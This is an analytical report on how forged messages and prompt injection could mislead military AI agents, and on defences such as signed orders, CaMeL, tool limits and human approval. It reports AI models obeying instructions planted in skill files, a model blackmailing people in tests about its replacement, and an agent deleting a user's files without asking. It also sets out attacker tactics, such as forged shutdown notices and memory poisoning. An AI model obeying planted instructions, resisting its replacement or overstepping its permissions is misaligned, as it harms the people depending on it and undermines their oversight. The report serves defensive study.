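Spoofing is a realistic way to mislead an agent about the battlefield, and independent readings are the best check on it. An agent could compare the patrol's satellite position with its last known location, its speed and a drone picture of the same trucks. Sensor readings contain no information about an agent's own future, but an opponent who had already planted a shutdown notice elsewhere could make it more believable by jamming a feed at the hour given in the notice.

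### Satellite links

A satellite's signal can cover a huge area, so it is easy to overhear. To write into the link, an opponent has to send a signal up to the satellite at the right frequency and with enough power. Many communications satellites repeat whatever they receive, so the opponent's signal might get through, but a receiver that checks authentication would discard it.

The U.S. Army describes another route, through the ground computers that control satellites. An intruder there could move a satellite out of position or shut off its sensors. An opponent might also try to send the satellite commands directly by radio. Either attack could deprive an agent of pictures or messages, but to put a sentence in the agent's context, the opponent would need to get into the traffic passing through the satellite, most naturally from a computer at one end. A protected satellite link is therefore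 at least as hard to insert forged messages into as a protected radio link, and an opponent would do better to attack the software it connects.

### The Army memo on NGC2

The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, describes four layers, including a transport layer with radios and satellite links and a common data layer that supplies the applications. An agent reading from the data layer would depend on every program that can write to it.

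On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army chief technology officer, signed a memo on the security of an early prototype of a battlefield communication system by the defence company Anduril and its partners, including Palantir. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access.

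The reported faults mostly concern who could see data, and as the drone videos showed, someone who can see data can't necessarily write it. But an intruder with lasting access might well be able to do both. Without a log, staff who found a false entry would struggle to learn who had made it or what else the intruder had changed.

The Army disputes that the memo describes the current system. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the Army and the vendor sort through the weaknesses quickly and put mitigations in place (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. None of them published test results that would let an outsider confirm the repairs.

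More recent reports give the Army's reply some support. *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors by August 2026. Officials said that each application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before admission. In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. But according to GAO, when the Army evaluated a test held in January and February 2026, it left a review of system vulnerabilities to future events. In the same evaluation, the Army judged the radios and other transport equipment resilient but acknowledged that the test had not pushed them to their limits.

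The memo describes one prototype at one moment, and nobody has reported that an enemy exploited the faults. But it shows that a system can reach live-fire exercises before anyone has properly secured it. Code scans look for flaws and malicious code in an application, but even a flawless application will deliver a false report that somebody typed into it.

### Tools that report their own retirement

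An order in a tool's reply should fail just as an order in a document should, but an agent has less reason to doubt a tool's report of its own status. If a database returns an offline message, the sensible response is to believe it and try something else.

This makes tool replies a natural place for a forged decommissioning notice. Genuine software often displays notices that a feature, service or version will soon be withdrawn, along with what to use instead. A tool reply saying that the agent's model will be retired at midnight would look much like these routine warnings, and would seem less out of place than the same message in an enemy notebook or a radio call. The false system messages that SentinelLABS found in malware imitated this kind of text, but their author could only place them in a file, whereas someone who controlled a tool could return them as its real output.

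An opponent would first have to compromise the tool, its supplier or the data it reads. The agent could still check the notice with the staff or against a list of planned retirements, as it could with a forged news story, provided that the list didn't come through the same tool.

### Procedure files and Skill-Inject

Many agents also read written procedures. A "skill" is a folder of instructions, sometimes with small programs, for a particular job, such as preparing slides. The agent sees a short description of each skill from the start and opens the full instructions when it decides it needs them. The closest equivalent at a headquarters is a standing operating procedure, which sets out how staff should do a recurring job.

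The usual rule against obeying documents fails here because the purpose of a skill is to give instructions. In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps an attacker. They planted instructions in 23 skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, making 202 combinations. Some of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as deleting files or locking them for ransom. Others were harmful only in some circumstances. Uploading a backup to a server, for instance, is good practice if the organisation owns the server but theft if an attacker does.

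These are the results for the plainly harmful instructions. The last column covers a smaller set, which the researchers tried at five places in the file.

| Model | Obeyed in a single run | Obeyed in at least one of five places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
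| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Opus 4.5 had followed the instructions in only 0.5% of attempts in the Gray Swan competition, where they arrived in outside material. The two tests used different tasks and scoring, so the ratio means little, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if models are more likely to follow instructions in a file where instructions belong. Schmotz and colleagues didn't tailor their attacks to each model, and they think a real attacker who did might succeed much more often. But they tested no models newer than late 2025.

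The instructions that depended on circumstances are closer to a forged military order. Without a policy, agents carried them out in 41.0% to 79.0% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then gave the agents a policy that either forbade or authorised the action. Averaged over three models, agents performed the action 26.1% of the time when it was forbidden and 43.1% of the time when it was authorised. A headquarters would want those figures to be close to 0% for forged procedures and 100% for genuine ones.

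Attackers who could add a sentence to the skill's short description, which is loaded alongside the operator's own instructions, raised the rate for forbidden actions by about 17 percentage points. Hiding the harmful steps in a separate program also helped, often because the agent ran the program without reading it, but the paper's text and table give different sizes for this effect.

Using other models to screen the skills worked moderately well. They approved 88% to 99% of clean skills and caught most of the altered ones. But most of the screening models also rejected skills with an added instruction that the policy had explicitly authorised. A person who knows the unit's procedures would still have to settle those cases.

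An enemy who wants to edit a brigade's procedure files can't do it from across the battlefield and would need an insider, a supplier or a site where staff download skills written by strangers. Schmotz and colleagues point out that users rarely read such files closely. Published descriptions of GenAI.mil don't establish whether its custom agents use this file format, but anyone who builds an agent and shares it with a team has to write instructions for it somewhere. A forged order that gets into these files is more likely to work than one that gets into any other feed discussed here.

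### Why a stored note outlasts the session

A language model doesn't learn from its conversations as they happen. When a session ends, the program discards the context. To give an agent a memory, developers have it write notes to a file or database. At the start of a later session, the program puts some or all of those notes back into the context.

A forged message that gets into the notes can therefore outlast its source. The staff might delete the notebook page from the bridge report, but the agent's note about it would remain. The note may also influence the agent more than the page did, because it is in the agent's own words and some programs place stored notes beside the operator's instructions instead of labelling them as outside material.

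Each new session is also another chance for the forgery to work. If an agent acted on a stored line once in 100 readings, and the program loaded the line into 200 sessions, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.99^{200}$, about 87%, assuming the readings were independent. They are not, so the true figure is probably lower. An opponent who got the line into the notes through a captured page or a web post would still get many attempts from one forgery, without writing to any link himself.

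A false notice of replacement can stay believable for longer if the agent records a relative date. An agent that saves the words "shutdown planned for tonight" will read the same warning every morning, and each time the shutdown will appear to be a few hours away. "Shutdown planned for 14 October" would be obviously wrong on the 15th.

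## How much do air gaps and curated inputs protect?

A forged message can still reach an agent on a closed network as ordinary text, among the patrol reports, captured files and news that a headquarters brings in every day. Isolation hinders the opponent more after the message arrives, because he can't see how the agent responded, revise his message or receive anything the agent sends. Selecting what the agent may read reduces his chances further. This selection is easy for an agent that answers questions about leave policy but much harder for one that studies enemy documents.

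### Air gaps, diodes and guards

An air-gapped network has no connection to less trusted networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019, last updated 2021) explains that data can enter or leave such a network only on removable media, such as a USB stick, or through a cross-domain solution. Carrying a stick from one system to the other bridges the gap. A network that took in no outside data would be safe from forged messages but of little use to an intelligence staff.

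A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in a single direction. Typically, one side has a light source and the other has only a sensor, so nothing can travel back. A diode that points inward lets a secret network receive data without leaking any. This is a serious obstacle to stealing secrets, but a forged message only has to travel in the direction the diode allows.

A cross-domain solution connects networks of different sensitivity. It blocks everything by default and passes only data that meets rules its owners have set in advance. People often call the part that inspects the data a guard. *Cross domain solution*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, covers manual as well as automatic transfers and allows for several devices working together. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, a US strategy called Raise the Bar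 applies to every cross-domain solution that protects classified government information.

Air gaps don't protect the largest known group of military agents, those on GenAI.mil, because that portal handles unclassified work and draws on the web.

### What a guard looks for

Suppose the brigade's agent runs on a secret network and battalion reports reach it from a less sensitive one. The bridge report, with the translated notebook page inside it, has to pass a guard. The Australian guide describes these checks:

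| Check | What it is meant to stop | Effect on a forged line that a reader could see |
|---|---|---|
| File type and structure | Unexpected kinds of file, or parts that break the format's rules | None, if the report is an ordinary document |
| Malware scan | Programs that attack computers | None, because the line is not a program |
| Conversion to a standard format | Hidden code and hidden data | None, because conversion keeps the meaning |
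| Classification label | Material too sensitive for the receiving network | None, because the page is going to a more secret network |
| Source | Data from an unexpected sender | None, because the battalion really sent it |
| Volume and timing | Unusual amounts of data, or data at unusual hours | None on a single page, though a flood of pages could raise an alarm |
| Human review | Anything a knowledgeable reviewer rejects | She may notice it, if she reads that far |

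Conversion is a strong defence against malware because the guard does not have to detect the malicious part. The guard takes the file apart, keeps what conforms to the format and builds a clean copy. The guide describes the goal as a file with different binary content but equivalent meaning. A forged message does its damage through its meaning, which conversion preserves.

Guards may also check what a document is about. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's cross-domain guide tells owners to consider the information itself as well as its format, and to have either an automatic rule or a knowledgeable reviewer approve its content and source. But it warns that people are bad at spotting hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. The guide could hardly have covered instructions written for language models, because nobody used the term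 "prompt injection" until 2022.

Companies that sell guards have since turned to AI. HSToday's *Information Dominance in the AI Era*, by Adam Maruyama of the guard maker Everfox, explains that older cross-domain transfers expected structured formats and discarded whatever did not fit. Generative AI needs free text, images, audio and video, so filters now have to preserve useful content while removing malicious code and "hidden data designed to subvert the AI model". Maruyama mostly discusses training data, and the tool he recommends rebuilds files from their known good contents. This may not remove a plain sentence in a captured notebook, because the sentence is neither hidden nor malformed.

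Owl Cyber Defense, another seller, compares its products to an immune system that protects AI from poisoned data. It describes inspecting data types and sources, which is useful, but it does not explain how a guard would recognise a false sentence from an approved source. F5's *IL5/6 won't save you* (2025) argues that prompt injection still threatens models with read-only access on the Pentagon's protected systems, including classified ones. F5 also sells security products, but its argument fits better with how guards work.

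Official advice now calls for checks on text aimed at models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends filtering for prompt injection and analysing what incoming text means. The NSA (2026), which co-wrote it, released it on 30 April. The advice is for people who build and run agents, so the filter would sit in front of the agent, and the guard at the network boundary might not make these checks.

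A newer approach to cross-domain transfers could include a check for text addressed to machines. According to NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), cross-domain protection is more than a single appliance placed between two networks to eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes a pipeline of functions, each adding confidence in the data as it moves. Public descriptions don't establish whether any guard on a military network has such a check.

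Even then, the filter would miss some forgeries. In the NCSC's December 2025 warning, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C advises developers to be wary of blocking known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword them. He also distrusts any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

A filter might catch instructions to an AI more easily in captured papers than in office email, because the commands in captured papers are meant for soldiers and one addressed to a machine stands out. This advantage will shrink as enemy forces adopt their own agents, since their genuine papers will then include instructions to machines. The filter could also miss a forged notice that the brigade's AI system will be replaced at midnight, because such a notice isn't addressed to anyone.

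### Agent.btz, Stuxnet and the USB stick

Malicious software has crossed onto closed networks many times. In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz spread through classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defence, wrote two years later that a foreign intelligence agency had put it on a flash drive, which somebody plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The Pentagon banned USB drives for more than a year. In 2011 *The Washington Post* reported that analysts first noticed the worm when it tried to contact its makers from inside a classified network.

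Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. Its makers, widely reported to be the United States and Israel, could not count on controlling it once it was inside, so they built its instructions into the program. *The New York Times* reported that Israel had tested it on centrifuges like Iran's. One part of the code recorded normal sensor readings and played them back while it interfered with the equipment, so forged sensor data had reached a closed network years before anyone connected a language model to one.

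In 2021 the security company ESET counted 17 sets of malware that attackers had built over about 15 years to cross air gaps. All of them relied on USB drives.

These cases show that a capable state can get a file onto a closed network, and that the network's own users often carry it across. They are weaker evidence about forged text, because no public report describes anyone crossing an air gap to plant a message for an AI agent. A worm, unlike text, has to run before it can do anything, so a scanner or a ban on USB drives may stop it. But a forger who uses captured papers can cross more easily than the makers of Agent.btz could, since staff import the papers on purpose, as they did at the document centre in Qatar.

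Forged text is also harder than a worm to detect by monitoring network connections. Agent.btz was discovered because it tried to contact its makers, but a forged line in a notebook makes no connections for a security team to notice.

### The contractor's Claude agent

On 29 October 2026 *WIRED* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an Accenture contractor had linked a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system used by several intelligence agencies. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), the agent ran there for two months earlier in the year before anyone identified it. The contractor had given it their own login, which had administrator access, so that it could write code and start cloud servers. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website.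 TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* treats the login leak as confirmed, which goes further than the other accounts.

An Accenture spokesperson told *WIRED* that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) points out that the company did not name the investigators or clarify whether it was denying that the connection and the data transfer had happened at all. The Pentagon declined to comment on the status of its systems.

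The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which is connected to the internet, so even if every detail is right, nobody crossed an air gap. The isolated networks are SIPRNet, for classified information, and JWICS, for top-secret material. *WIRED* reported no sign that hackers had reached either.

The same connection could also have carried forged messages back. IBTimes UK reports that the outside website had a known flaw through which attackers could inject instructions into a programming agent. There is no public evidence that anyone used it, but a forged order sent this way would have reached an agent with administrator's rights. A list of approved sources would not have protected that agent, because the people who keep such lists did not know it was there.

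Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, told *WIRED* that developers often test tools on the unclassified NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks, and that code could behave normally during testing and maliciously after the move. An altered procedure file or set of standing instructions could reach a classified network the same way if staff tested an agent on NIPRNet and then copied it across.

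### What isolation takes from an opponent

Someone attacking a commercial assistant can usually buy access to it and see how it behaves. An opponent targeting an agent on a closed network mostly has to guess. He can narrow down the model, because the Department of War has named the companies whose models it is putting on classified networks. But he probably does not know the agent's standing instructions, which tools it has, or how a document looks by the time it reaches the agent's context. His forged order might, for example, tell the agent to remove a crossing from a watch list when it has no tool for doing that. A stolen network map or information from an insider would improve his guesses.

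The forger also loses the chance to refine his message against the real agent. David C thinks an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and advises operators to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of this. On a closed network this is slow, because each new version may have to wait until a patrol finds another notebook, and the forger never learns why the last one failed.

Nobody has published a test of how much it hinders a forger not to see the results of his attempts. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, some defences stopped every fixed attack but usually failed once the attacker could see each result and try again. This hints at the size of the effect but probably exaggerates it, since a forger can practise on a copy of the model at home. If all his failed versions fail there, the headquarters also gets no early warning.

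An air gap protects secrets very well because it stops the agent from sending anything back to a forger. An attack like EchoLeak, which made an office assistant send confidential data to a stranger, is pointless on a network with no route out. But the line on the notebook page is meant to make the agent leave a crossing out of its answer, and this can work without a route out because the planner who reads the answer is on the same network. The opponent can then check whether it worked by watching the river to see whether anyone comes.

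Isolation also creates problems for the defender. Software on a closed network is harder to update, and according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's cross-domain guide, something can get in during routine maintenance and patching. A headquarters that puts off this work may end up with an older model that is worse at resisting planted orders. And if an isolated agent reads that its supplier is withdrawing its model, it can't check the supplier's website for the announcement.

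### Curation

A headquarters can limit what an agent reads, what it can do and who decides which items reach it. Curated input usually means limiting what the agent reads, as with the Army's chatbot for recruiters. An enemy would then have to get a forgery approved, or alter a document that staff had already approved.

Ask Sage, a platform on which the Army has spent at least $11 million, applies the idea to commercial models. Air Force Times reports that users can restrict which Army data a model may reach, and that the platform isolates that data from users' prompts and from outside sources. Liav Caspi, the former Israeli cyber officer, compared a successful injection there to an insider locked in one room who can't carry anything out. The comparison is apt, but a compromised model could still give false answers to the people who query it.

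Restricting an agent's tools also limits the damage a forged message can do. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in *Scientific American*'s "How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?" that the Pentagon's Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. She described it as appearing only in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment, with no connection to "effectors", a military word for weapons and other systems that act on the world.

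David C relays a rule for setting these limits from an online exchange between two developers. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent summarising a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's privileges. An agent at a brigade headquarters that processed an enemy soldier's captured notebook would have no privileges there, because the soldier has none.

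Air gaps and curated inputs are part of the case against reading too much into laboratory results. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter and a co-author object that some warnings about military AI cite tests that don't come close to real, responsible use. They mainly criticize studies in which off-the-shelf models, asked for advice in a crisis, often recommended escalating as far as nuclear war. In their own study, adding an instruction such as "be cautious" to the prompt significantly reduced escalation, and they expect purpose-built systems with layers of control to do much better.

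The complaint partly applies to forged messages too. Agents in the injection contests often had tools that a careful headquarters would withhold, and a test that ignores this overstates the harm. But a forger is trying to defeat the extra instruction, which nobody in the crisis studies was doing. Panter and his co-author also want the department to build its own capacity for rigorous technical evaluation. Testing a curated agent with forged inputs would be a good use of that capacity, and would show how much protection the curation provides.

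The Pentagon's plans may also go beyond responsible use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's agent guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, also released this guidance, and the next day the department announced its agreements to put eight companies' AI on classified networks. Those agreements are compatible with the guidance if the models only answer questions. But Agent Network scans intelligence and prepares options for commanders, which is harder to class as low-risk.

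The main limit on curation is that intelligence staff need to read what the enemy wrote, so they can't leave it out of the approved collection. They can still sort it by origin. Maruyama suggests attaching labels to files, checking them again at the network boundary, and keeping some kinds of data in separate databases for the model to search. He proposes this mainly so that an agency can delete material it has no right to keep, but it would also let a brigade keep enemy writing apart from its own orders.

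Human curation can help a forger, because a linguist sorting captured pages sets aside the shopping lists and sends on whatever looks important. The British officers who prepared the letter in the briefcase understood this and made it a letter between generals.

### 200 planted items

Invented numbers help to show how much selection could achieve. Suppose an opponent plants 200 forged orders, all of them reach the agent, and it obeys each with a probability of 0.5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

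$$1-(1-0.005)^{200}\approx 63\%.$$

Now suppose that only one item in 50 gets through. Each planted order then has a chance of $0.005/50$, or one in 10,000, and the chance of at least one success falls to

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{200}\approx 2\%.$$

To get back to 63%, the opponent would have to plant 10,000 items. He could do that on the web but hardly with notebooks.

A guard that passes every well-formed document accounts for almost none of the factor of 50. Staff who choose one page in 50 might account for it, but only if they are as likely to reject a forged page as any other. If the forger makes his pages look important enough that staff choose one in five of them, the result is about 18%.

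The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as it was for repeated attempts on commercial models. The 200 items probably come from the same author and rely on the same few tricks, and the same model reads them all under the same standing instructions. If a trick either always works on this agent or never does, planting it 200 times is no better than planting it once. So 63% is an upper limit for items that resemble one another, and an opponent whose items really differed would come closer to it.

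The result is very different if the items are false reports, because the agent has much less reason to reject them. Suppose it accepts half of the reports it reads. If one item in 50 gets through, the chance that it accepts at least one of the 200 is still about 87%. To reduce that to 2%, the staff would have to stop all but one item in 5,000. If they were as strict with genuine enemy papers, the agent would have almost none to read.

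## What stops a forged message that has got in?

A headquarters can keep an agent from acting on most forged orders by using software outside the model to check who sent each instruction and limit what the agent can do. These defences are weaker against forged notices, because an agent that believes a false report can do harm using only actions its operators permit. Notices of the agent's own replacement are a partial exception, because a headquarters can arrange a shutdown so that the agent's reaction hardly matters. Researchers have tested some of these defences on civilian tasks, but apparently none against forged military messages.

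The table lists the defences roughly in the order in which a message meets them.

| Defence | Effect on a forged order | Effect on a forged notice | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and labels | Strong, unless the opponent has stolen an account | Show who sent it, but not whether it is true | Some, on civilian agents |
| Planning before reading | Prevents new actions, but not a distorted summary | Should prevent drastic reactions, but the false fact remains | Yes for orders, no for notices of replacement |
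| Limits on tools | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage, but can't keep the agent working | Some, on civilian agents |
| Human approval and a second channel | Depends on how carefully people check | The same | None with forged military messages |
| Shutdown from outside the agent | Lets the agent ignore orders to stop | Leaves little for a false notice to achieve | None of the whole arrangement |
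| Records of what the agent read and wrote | Help staff to undo the damage | The same | None with forged military messages |

### Signed orders and labelled data

A gateway, meaning an ordinary program between the message system and the model, can check an order before the model sees it. It could work like this:

1. The headquarters gives the gateway a list of the people who may direct the agent, with their public keys and the kinds of order each may give.
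2. When a message arrives, the gateway checks the signature against an exact copy of the original.
3. It checks the time and serial number, so that an opponent can't resend an old order.
4. It checks that the order is within the sender's authority. A supply officer might be able to change a delivery but not the watch list.
5. It puts a valid order in a part of the context that only the gateway can write to. Everything else goes in as data, with a label giving its origin.

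The signature check would reject the notebook page in the bridge report, but not an order from a stolen account. The limit on each sender's authority would then restrict what the opponent could order, and the headquarters could require two officers to sign any serious order. If an opponent had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of controlling each officer's account, and the two chances were independent, he would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of controlling both. One break-in might give him both accounts, though, so the officers should sign on separate devices.

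Labels have to survive when the agent rewrites what it has read. Wang and colleagues describe defences that mark information as trusted or untrusted and prevent untrusted data from triggering sensitive actions. A cautious rule gives a summary the lowest trust level $L$ of any item $x_i$ that went into it:

$$L(\text{summary})=\min\big(L(x_1),\dots,L(x_n)\big).$$

Under this rule, the summary of the bridge report would have kept the notebook's label instead of passing as the brigade's own work. But low labels spread quickly. If one report in ten contained enemy writing, a summary of 31 reports would be free of it only about 4% of the time ($0.9^{31}$). Most of the database would soon have the lowest label, and staff would start to ignore the label. Some defences try to label only the material that influenced the output, but a few of these use another language model to judge which material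 did, and that model can be wrong.

A signature does little to show that a notice is true, except when the notice is about the agent's own replacement. Only a few people can decide to replace the agent, and the headquarters knows who they are. The headquarters can therefore tell the agent to disregard any news of its replacement that lacks an administrator's signature, and lose almost nothing by doing so.

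Agents that exchange messages also need to know who they are dealing with. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a CNAS submission to the US government, points out that Google's Agent2Agent protocol protects the channel between two agents but doesn't let either agent know who built the other or what model it runs. The submission recommends an open standard for verifying an agent's identity. This would expose some impostors, but a genuine agent that had accepted a forged message would still pass the identity check.

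### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps outside material away from the model that decides what to do. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. A planner might, for example, ask the agent to summarise changes at the crossing sites and send the result to the operations officer.

1. The privileged model reads the planner's request and a description of each tool. It doesn't see any reports.
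2. It writes a short program that searches the reports, has them summarised and sends the summary to the operations officer.
3. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs the summary, it calls the quarantined model, which reads the reports but has no tools.
4. The interpreter records which sources each piece of data depends on.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the data against fixed rules, such as a list of people who may receive the summary.

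If the notebook page contained an order to take the crossing off the watch list, the list would stay the same, because the program has no step for changing it and the model that read the page can't add one. But the forged order in the bridge report was only to leave the crossing out of the machine's answer, which the quarantined model could do while writing the summary. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupted summary may not break any rule that software can check, and they recommend human review for this kind of text.

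CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test bed of simulated office work, and completed a comparable number of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues later tested it on newer models and groups of agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They divided AgentDojo's tools among agents that delegated work to one another, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. With CaMeL on every agent, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable of the five, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that adaptive attacks might still succeed against it.

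These were benchmark attacks, which normally make a defence look better than it is. That matters less for CaMeL than for a filter, because rewording a planted instruction doesn't help an attacker if the privileged model never receives it.

On 112 multi-step professional tasks with no attacker, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before the tools return anything. The researchers therefore had to give it a full description of each tool's output format, which an ordinary agent can infer from the output itself.

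A headquarters would also have a problem when a planner tells the agent to follow the latest order from division, because the privileged model isn't allowed to read that order and so can't base a plan on it. The gateway could solve this by passing only verified orders to the privileged model. The agent could then follow orders from division while ignoring instructions in a notebook, but an opponent with a stolen account could again send it forged orders. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, raise a similar objection to the original design, which assumes that the user's request is trustworthy.

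### When one agent briefs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that agents protected individually by CaMeL can fail as a group. In their example, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. A second agent fetched the records from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Both agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to a third, message-handling agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

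The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the data keeps its record of origin. No attack succeeded in 4,745 runs across the five models. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL scored an average of 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models. Any headquarters whose agents pass work to one another would need something similar, because protecting each agent separately left this gap.

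### False facts and permitted choices

A plan written in advance often contains choices, such as taking the northern route if the bridge is down. False data can determine which option the agent takes, though it can't add a new one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, where the planner has to prepare for many possible situations. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard benchmark. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could still send an agent to an attacker's website, because the plan already had a step for handling cookie notices.

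Separating planning from reading gave very little protection against false data. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that false data steered ordinary agents in 94.4% of cases and agents with separate planning in 89.5%. Both kinds of agent used a small open model to read the screen, so a stronger model might be harder to fool.

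Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the researchers' defence, COBRA, limits which sites it may contact, which tools it may use and which values it may enter on each branch. If the request lacks an important value and no approved source can supply it, COBRA asks the user. None of the 199 attacks in the researchers' own benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the usefulness of the simpler design.

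That benchmark counted an attack as a success only if the harmful action broke the limits in force. An agent that takes the permitted northern route because of a false report breaks none of them. The planner could guard against this by requiring a particular source, such as an engineer's signed report or a drone picture, before the agent accepts that the bridge is down. That would work for a decision she can foresee, but an intelligence agent often has only one doubtful source and still has to draw what it can from it.

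Separate planning should help more with a forged notice that the agent itself will be replaced. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, the model that read about the replacement could also send emails. Under CaMeL, the model that reads the notice has no tools, and the model that plans never sees it. The model that reads the notice could still distort its summary or stop working, but it couldn't email a threat. Nobody appears to have run the blackmail tests on an agent of this design, although that would be fairly simple.

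### Fewer tools and a budget for irreversible steps

Under the principle of least privilege, every agent gets only the access its current task requires. This limits the damage from both forged orders and forged notices, because the restriction applies whatever the agent's reason for acting. Hayum and colleagues also advise treating reversible actions, such as drafting an email, differently from irreversible ones.

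A series of small permitted steps can still add up to something serious. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an "irreversibility budget" as part of a control framework for military agents. Each action $a_j$ has a score $\iota(a_j)$ between 0, for something like reading a database, and 1, for something like sending an authorisation to release a weapon. The software keeps a running total,

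$$I(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\iota(a_j),$$

and the agent has to pause for a person's approval when the total reaches a limit set by the commander. If moving a drone scored 0.1 and the limit were 5, the agent would have to pause after 50 moves.

The budget would catch an agent that a forger had prompted to take many actions in quick succession, but not one that left a crossing out of a summary. Writing a summary would score close to zero, even though a commander might take an irreversible action based on it an hour later.

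Limits on tools also don't help if the forged notice persuades the agent to stop, since stopping doesn't require a tool. None of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed protects an agent's availability, meaning its ability to keep working under attack. A separate monitoring program could partly fill this gap by alerting staff whenever the agent stopped without a signed order, and restarting it without the suspect message in its context.

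### Approval by people in a hurry

Requiring a person to approve serious actions is the most familiar safeguard, and it can stop the effects of both kinds of forgery. It works only if the agent asks at the right time and the person understands the request. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval, which they call "an illusion of oversight". They also mention an agent that misunderstood an instruction and deleted everything on a user's hard drive without asking. They recommend that developers and organisations decide in advance which actions need approval, rather than leave the choice to the agent.

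People who have to decide quickly tend to accept a machine's output. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British military inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have changed its classification. It also found that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

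An officer approving a change to a watch list usually has more than a minute, and doesn't think a missile is coming towards him. But an opponent can choose when to act, and would do best to send a forgery when the staff are busiest. Habit makes the problem worse. If one request in 1,000 results from a forgery, an officer who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time, and will come to think checking is a waste of effort.

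Of the 41 defences in the survey by Wang and colleagues, ten depend on users to state rules or grant permission. The survey lists users' willingness and ability to do this as an open problem. A headquarters could test its own staff by mixing harmless fake requests in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should also show reviewers the original message, because an agent that has accepted a forgery as genuine will unintentionally mislead them when it explains the action it proposes.

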